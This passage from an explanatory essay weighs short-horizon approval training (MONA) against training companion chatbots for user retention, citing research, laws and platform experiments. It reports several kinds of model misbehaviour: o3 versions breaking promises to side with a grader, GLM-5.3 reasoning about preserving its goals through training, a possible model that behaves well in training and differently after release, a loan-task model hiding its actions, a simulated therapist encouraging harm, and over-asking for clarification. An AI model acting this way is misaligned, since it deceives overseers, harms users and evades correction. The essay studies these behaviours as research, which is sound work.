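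Ngo adds that the translation also works in reverse, because every approval score corresponds to some long-horizon reward that would favour the same actions. If M is the score for the current action and M′ is the highest score available at the next step, the equivalent reward is

R = M − γM′.

In the worked example with an overseer, the sober answer scored 0.9 and flattery 0.7. At a discount of 0.9, the equivalent reward is the full score if the user leaves for good, and the score minus 0.81 if they come back. An agent trained over a long horizon on this reward would also choose the sober answer. But the 0.81 penalty exactly equals the value of a return visit to the chatbot. The equivalence is mathematically sound, but a company would have to penalize its own retention to use it.

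Ngo also doubts that forecasts keep manipulation out. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda for AI. The overseer has to imagine the rest of the book to judge the opening paragraph, and may be swayed by the propaganda in the process. Ngo argues that a forecast too vague to reproduce the propaganda will usually also be too vague to show whether the novel is good. An overseer who imagines three months of affectionate replies could be charmed in the same way. But the problem seems milder for chatbots, because an overseer can foresee that a user will stop calling friends without imagining the exact words that lead to it.

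Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Ngo that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking, and didn't consider myopic thinking a major benefit of the method. Shah defended the method because small mistakes in approval are unlikely to make disastrous behaviour worthwhile, as small mistakes in an ordinary reward can. Shah gave the example of a boat-racing program that learned to drive in circles, which a person judging each move would not have approved.

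The worked example gives some support to Shah. Suppose the overseer scores a style 0.1 too high at every session. Under MONA, the mistake adds 0.1 to that style's score. Under ordinary training with a discount of 0.9, it adds 0.18 if users return with probability 0.5, and 0.36 if the probability is 0.8. So a long horizon magnifies mistakes most for the styles that bring users back most often.

Ngo replied that an overseer who notices bad behaviour could also penalize it through an ordinary reward, and that useful approval requires predicting consequences in any case. The two concluded that they mainly disagreed about whether people can approve of an action without estimating how good its consequences are. When judging behaviour that might foster dependence, people sometimes can. For example, an annotator can reject a guilt-tripping farewell because it is disrespectful, without predicting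 what the user will do next month. But judging whether a fifth conversation about the same argument helps or harms the user does require a prediction.

### Experiments on what models aim for

Ngo and Shah were arguing about hypothetical systems, but researchers have since tested whether training changes what models try to achieve. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for models that act on their beliefs about what earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores their output.

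The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task. If the copies behave differently, their beliefs about the grader must be affecting what they do.

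The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent after learning that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average during training.

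Højmark and colleagues didn't test chatbots on companionship or retention, and they warn that a model may seek reward in some settings and not in others. Their result still matters for short-horizon training because a model that aims for whatever it predicts its graders want could try to retain users, even if its actual reward never depended on return visits. It might infer from published reports about companies' growth targets that its own company wants users to return. Nobody has shown this happening, but the same method could test for it. Researchers would teach one copy of a chatbot that its grader rewards return visits and another that its grader rewards finished conversations, then compare how the two respond when users say goodbye.

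Some models also consider how training will change them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that its actions could be reinforced and become more common. The researchers hadn't prompted this, and the tasks didn't mention training. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared, but similar reasoning could preserve goals they would reject. The researchers' best guess is that this reasoning came from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning.

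A discount of 0 doesn't prevent this kind of foresight, because a model that reasons about its own training can consider the future within a single reply. If such a model had come to value keeping its users, it might give sober answers during training to avoid having that goal changed, then behave differently after release. Højmark and Newman recommend searching for this reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model. The developer of a companion chatbot would also want to compare the chatbot's behaviour with real users to its behaviour in training.

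### What the law restricts

California and China both have laws in force on companion chatbots. Neither expressly forbids companies from training on retention or using it to choose which version to release.

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. As enacted, it requires companies to tell people they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled, and to have a procedure for handling talk of suicide. Companies must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, but none of the law's provisions limits engagement.

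An earlier draft of the bill, which a California Assembly committee analysed in July 2025, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The clause also covered rewards given at unpredictable intervals, as in slot machines. Legislators removed it before passing the bill. Even if it had stayed in the bill, the clause dealt with what the chatbot did to users, so a company could have argued that it was free to compare versions by retention as long as the chatbot didn't push people to stay.

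China's rules come closer to addressing the metric. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not pander excessively to users or induce emotional dependence in ways that damage users' real relationships. 张 and 蔡 (2026), in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*, describe another rule, which bars providers from making user addiction or dependence a goal of the service. These protections apply to adults as well as minors.

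A regulator could try to apply the rule about goals to a company that ranks its chatbots by day-30 retention. The company would presumably answer that its goal is usefulness and that return visits measure it, as OpenAI has argued about ChatGPT. The rule would be easier to apply if the company's own tests showed that the winning version made users more dependent, so companies have a reason not to test for dependence.

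The Chinese rules also require providers to end the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbid them from keeping the user with further conversation. This would seem to rule out the curiosity hook at a farewell. Companies also need separate consent before training on sensitive personal information from users' conversations, which could reduce how much training data comes from the most emotionally involved users.

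The fines are small for a large company. Latham & Watkins put the usual fines for serious violations at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), rising to 200,000 yuan when a violation harms someone's life or health. A stronger threat is that authorities can order a provider to stop offering the service. The rules exclude work assistants, question-answering tools and educational services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, so a general chatbot that some people use for company could be hard to classify.

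Chen Liang, a law school dean quoted in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), expects the rules to push companies away from maximizing "stickiness". This may happen, but the rules don't directly require it.

Oregon and Washington have passed stricter laws than California's, but neither takes effect until 1 January 2027, according to *The Rest of the West*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF. Washington's law requires reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Oregon's requires companies to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. These duties concern how chatbots behave towards children, and leave companies free to select for retention among adults.

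A law against using retention as a metric would be hard to enforce from outside the company. An inspector can test whether a chatbot tries to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye, but would need internal records to learn how the company chose its reward or why it picked one candidate model over another. The public only knows that HH brought more people back each day because four employees told reporters.

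## What short-horizon training costs

Short-horizon training has drawbacks even when a company keeps retention out of every stage of training. The chatbot may never learn good strategies that no overseer could have foreseen, and training doesn't directly reward its replies for helping users later. Platforms have also sometimes found that waiting longer before judging a change protected users from products that did well in quick tests.

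### Strategies the overseer can't foresee

In the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because an overseer would have had to see its value in advance. They expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition, but they still think it could exceed human ability.

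Winning at Go is a perfectly specified reward, so a baffling move that helps win the game, such as AlphaGo's Move 37, is a good one. When the reward is flawed, a baffling strategy may be a discovery or may exploit the flaw, and people can't always tell which. Return visits are a badly flawed measure of what a chatbot does for its users. If a chatbot found a strange style of reply that kept people coming back and nobody could explain why, its designers would have little reason to assume that the style helped users.

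The MONA experiments provide little evidence about how much performance is lost through short-horizon training, because Farquhar and colleagues built their tasks so that the strategy an overseer might miss was always a bad one. Measuring the loss would require a task with an excellent strategy that overseers reject.

*Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) shows that a fixed horizon can fail badly without approval. It considers programs that choose experiments by how much they expect to learn, per unit of cost, within a set number of steps. For any such number, there is a problem whose useful result lies one step beyond it, for instance because the program must first build a series of tools. The proof doesn't cover a free-form score, such as a language model's judgement, because that score can include the value of gaining an ability for later. MONA's approval can also include that value, so how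 much capability is lost depends on how much the overseer can foresee.

### Whether the 2025 advice still holds

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025 because they considered those systems too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to justify losing performance. They recommended better monitoring instead. They expected their advice to change once developers could no longer detect or correct important kinds of reward hacking, especially if models became able to copy themselves.

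Agents are no longer weak. *Infrathon* (2026) tests them on improving the infrastructure that trains and runs AI models, with 12 to 24 hours per task. One experiment compared a single long run with the best of two half-length or four quarter-length runs, using the same total computing time. GPT-6 Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three. In four of the twelve comparisons, the short runs were ahead when their time ran out, but the long run later overtook them.

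These results concern how long an agent works, not how training assigns credit. An agent trained with MONA could also work for 24 hours, but it would have had to learn from an overseer's forecasts which choices in the first hour improve results in the twentieth, and such effects are hard to predict. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) takes the opposite approach, using a language model's reasoning to estimate in hindsight how much each step contributed to the outcome.

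The argument from weakness no longer holds for agents that work this long. But the disadvantage of following MONA has probably grown too, because credit for later results is most useful on long tasks.

Farquhar and colleagues also think MONA might be needed sooner than they otherwise advise if a developer cares a great deal about some safety property, can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Protecting users from dependence arguably fits this exception, because no current monitor reliably detects dependence from a conversation.

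A company can use different horizons for different tasks. It could give a coding agent credit for a whole day's work if reliable tests check the result, but limit credit to a single conversation when a chatbot talks with people about their lives. Neither kind of training needs to reward the model for the user's next visit. Training the coding agent would still require care, since Farquhar and colleagues warn against full-horizon training when part of the reward comes from a monitor. In their loan task, such training taught the model to hide what it was doing.

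### A tutor who withholds the answer

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for the answer to an algebra problem. Students rate being told the answer 0.9 and getting a hint 0.7. Half of them nearly understand the problem, and a hint raises their score on a test next month by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other half are missing an earlier idea, so the hint doesn't help them. Being told the answer helps nobody on the test. If the rating and the later gain count equally, the tutor's options compare as follows:

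| What the tutor does | Average rating | Average gain on the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells everyone the answer | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Gives everyone a hint | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Gives hints only to those who nearly understand | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.05 |

Training on ratings alone favours telling everyone the answer. An overseer who knows that hints help on average can correct this by giving hints any approval above 0.2.

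To get the best result, the overseer has to know which students nearly understand. An experienced teacher may be able to tell from their working. If not, a model trained on the actual test scores could still learn to separate the two groups, perhaps from a clue in their messages that teachers have missed. MONA gives up that possibility and so loses 0.10 per reply in this example. But the simulated therapist trained by Williams and colleagues also used subtle clues to learn which users it could safely encourage to do harm.

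A developer can recover some of the loss by studying outcomes separately from training. It could randomly assign students to receive hints or answers, test them a month later without the chatbot, and show the results to its overseers. Their approval would then reflect what helped earlier students, but no reply would be rewarded for its later effect on the student who received it. This method is slow and finds only the benefits that researchers think to look for. Overseers would probably never discover, for example, that a student learned because of a particular combination of twenty small choices by the chatbot.

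### Credit for the next few turns

Clarifying questions pose a similar problem on a much shorter timescale. They do little for the user immediately but can save trouble a few turns later. Chatbots that Meta trained on users' heart reactions, for example, learned to ask fewer follow-up questions.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to take later turns into account. For each possible reply, GPT-4o-mini played a user with a goal in mind and continued the conversation for up to three turns. The reply's score was the average, over these simulated continuations, of

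task success + interactivity − length penalty.

Task success could mean, for example, that the final code passed its tests. Another language model rated interactivity from 0 to 1. The length penalty grew with the amount of text, up to 1.

In one example, a user asked for a function to split a text file into words. The original model guessed the user's preferences, adding steps such as removing common words, and its final program was wrong. The trained model first asked about those preferences, then wrote a program that passed every test. A judge that rated only the helpfulness of the first reply preferred the guess, but the question scored higher when the score included later turns, by the widest margin when it included two or three.

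The researchers compared the trained model with an untrained Llama told to ask questions. One trained version solved 13 percent of coding problems and 16.5 percent of maths problems, while the untrained model solved 11 percent and 12.5 percent.

In another experiment, 201 people each wrote a document with help from one of the chatbots. Those who used the trained model were 17.6 percent more satisfied and spent 10.4 percent less time than those who used the original. One person complained that the original had "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Everyone had to complete at least eight turns, so the study can't show whether people would have finished in fewer.

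The training also led the model to ask for unnecessary clarification. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53 percent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 percent, but also on 28 percent of clear ones, up from 10 percent.

This is good evidence for basing rewards on a few turns within a task. It is weaker evidence against approval-based training, because Wu and colleagues compared their method only with rewards for the reply as it stood. None of those rewards came from an overseer estimating how useful the reply would be later. An overseer who noticed that a request was ambiguous could have rewarded a clarifying question immediately.

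The method would need changes for a companion chatbot. Chai rewarded replies that kept people talking, whereas this method's length penalty discourages padding. But once the penalty reaches its maximum, a longer conversation adds no further penalty, and the interactivity score still rewards engagement. The simulated users came with a task and left when the conversation ended, so they couldn't become dependent.

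### When a longer window protected users

Google's search advertising is an older example of a company learning from results over a longer period. Showing more ads can look profitable in a short test, but people who see poor ads gradually learn to ignore ads, an effect Google calls "ads blindness".

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured this learning in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They showed two groups different ads, usually for about three months, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what they had seen before. To track the change as it happened, the researchers also compared people who had seen the new ads for weeks with people who saw them for only one day.

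*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked drove the change. Google gave ad quality more weight in its auction and halved the number of ads on its mobile search pages over two years. The paper describes the effects on both users and the business as positive.

A chatbot company could use the same design to look for dependence. Two groups would use different versions of the chatbot for three months, then both would use the same neutral chatbot, or none, for a week. If one group was more distressed that week or had more trouble writing an apology unaided, the difference would be due to the version it had used before.

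Social media companies have found similar delays. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence from a workshop with people from seven large platforms. Facebook had removed some of its quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, seeing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy", watch time fell by 0.5 percent in three weeks, then recovered, and by three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

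Companies usually test a change for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. A test that short could have led Facebook to drop its filters and YouTube to keep promoting trashy videos.

However, people who use a platform more aren't necessarily better off. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. They add that a small average effect can hide a much larger one in a vulnerable group.

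The closest evidence for chatbots is the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which the relationship-seeking versions became less appealing while attachment grew. A developer who waited a month before deciding would have had less reason to choose those versions based on ratings, but not necessarily based on return visits. No chatbot company appears to have published a comparison lasting a year or more.

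### Who has to look ahead

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how far ahead a user must look to get what they really want from a system that maximizes engagement. In the model, which builds on one by Kleinberg and colleagues, the user's reflective side decides whether to engage with each offer, and the impulsive side determines for how long.

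Suppose the system can offer something tempting, worth *a* to the user, or something better, worth *b*. The tempting option keeps people engaged longer, so the system offers it by default. The user can refuse it to show that they want the better option, but then they get nothing from that interaction.

Let γ be the user's own discount factor. In the simplest case, a single refusal is enough to change what the system offers. Accepting the tempting option every time is worth a / (1 − γ), while refusing once and getting the better option from then on is worth γb / (1 − γ). Refusing is therefore worthwhile when γb is greater than a. If H = 1 / (1 − γ) is roughly the number of interactions the user looks ahead, the condition becomes

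H > b / (b − a).

If the tempting option is worth 0.8 and the better one 0.9, the user has to look more than nine interactions ahead to refuse the tempting one. A less patient user keeps accepting it, and the system learns to keep offering it.

Shirali shows that the required horizon is shorter when users can send a costly signal of disinterest. If they can click a button to do so at a cost of 0.05, and the tempting option holds people twice as long as the better one, the horizon falls from 9 interactions to 5.5. In practice, few people use such controls. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document showing that only 0.72 percent of people hid the number of likes when they had to choose to, but 35 percent left it hidden when that was the default.

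Shortening the system's horizon doesn't help the user if the system is still rewarded for engagement. The system's discount factor doesn't appear in the condition. Even with a discount factor of 0, the tempting option earns the system more, because its immediate reward is the length of the current engagement. In some cases, a more far-sighted system can be easier to steer, because it responds to slighter signs of disinterest.

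Shirali's examples include a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating them rather than helping them make real progress. In the model, users know what each option is worth to them and can refuse the tempting one. Dependent users may be unable to do so, and people who are enjoying flattery may not recognize it as something to refuse. With MONA, an overseer can look ahead for users, so they don't need to be far-sighted themselves, provided that the overseer's approval outweighs any immediate reward for engagement.

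### Benefit or return

Whether a longer window helps the user depends on what the company measures at the end of it. Suppose a tutoring company waits a month before judging its chatbot. Scoring it on how well students do on a test without help would reward it for making them independent, but scoring it on how many come back for another lesson would reward it for leaving them in need of more help.

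Google, Facebook and YouTube measured ad clicks, activity and watch time, not benefit to users. The longer window still protected users because those annoyed by poor ads and clickbait clicked less or used the platform less. Dependent users keep coming back despite the harm, so a longer window would only make the chatbot look better.

Even a measure of real benefit can be risky as a training reward if the chatbot can influence it. An attached user might rate a companion chatbot highly in a survey. A test that students take alone is harder to influence, although a tutor could still teach only what the test covers. Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA most valuable when measures of outcomes are imperfect. In that case, it is safer to use long-run measures to compare finished versions and inform the overseer than to use them to reward individual replies.

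### The commercial cost

Nobody appears to have published how much usage a chatbot company loses by switching to short-horizon training. The best figures come from social media feeds. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. Twitter users in a similar long-running test saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. These tests removed most of the ranking by predicted engagement, which is a much bigger change than no longer rewarding a chatbot for return visits.

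Chai's 2023 experiments suggest a smaller loss. Its best reward model favoured replies that users wouldn't reject and that kept them talking. With a reward model that only avoided rejected replies, conversations were about 11 percent shorter and about 4 percent fewer users were active on day 30, though the difference in active users is within the margin of error.

Even a 4 percent loss would matter to a company like OpenAI, which in late 2025 wanted 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. Some of the loss might be temporary, as it was when YouTube demoted trashy videos. But if a safer chatbot helps dependent users stop, the company should expect to lose their visits for good.
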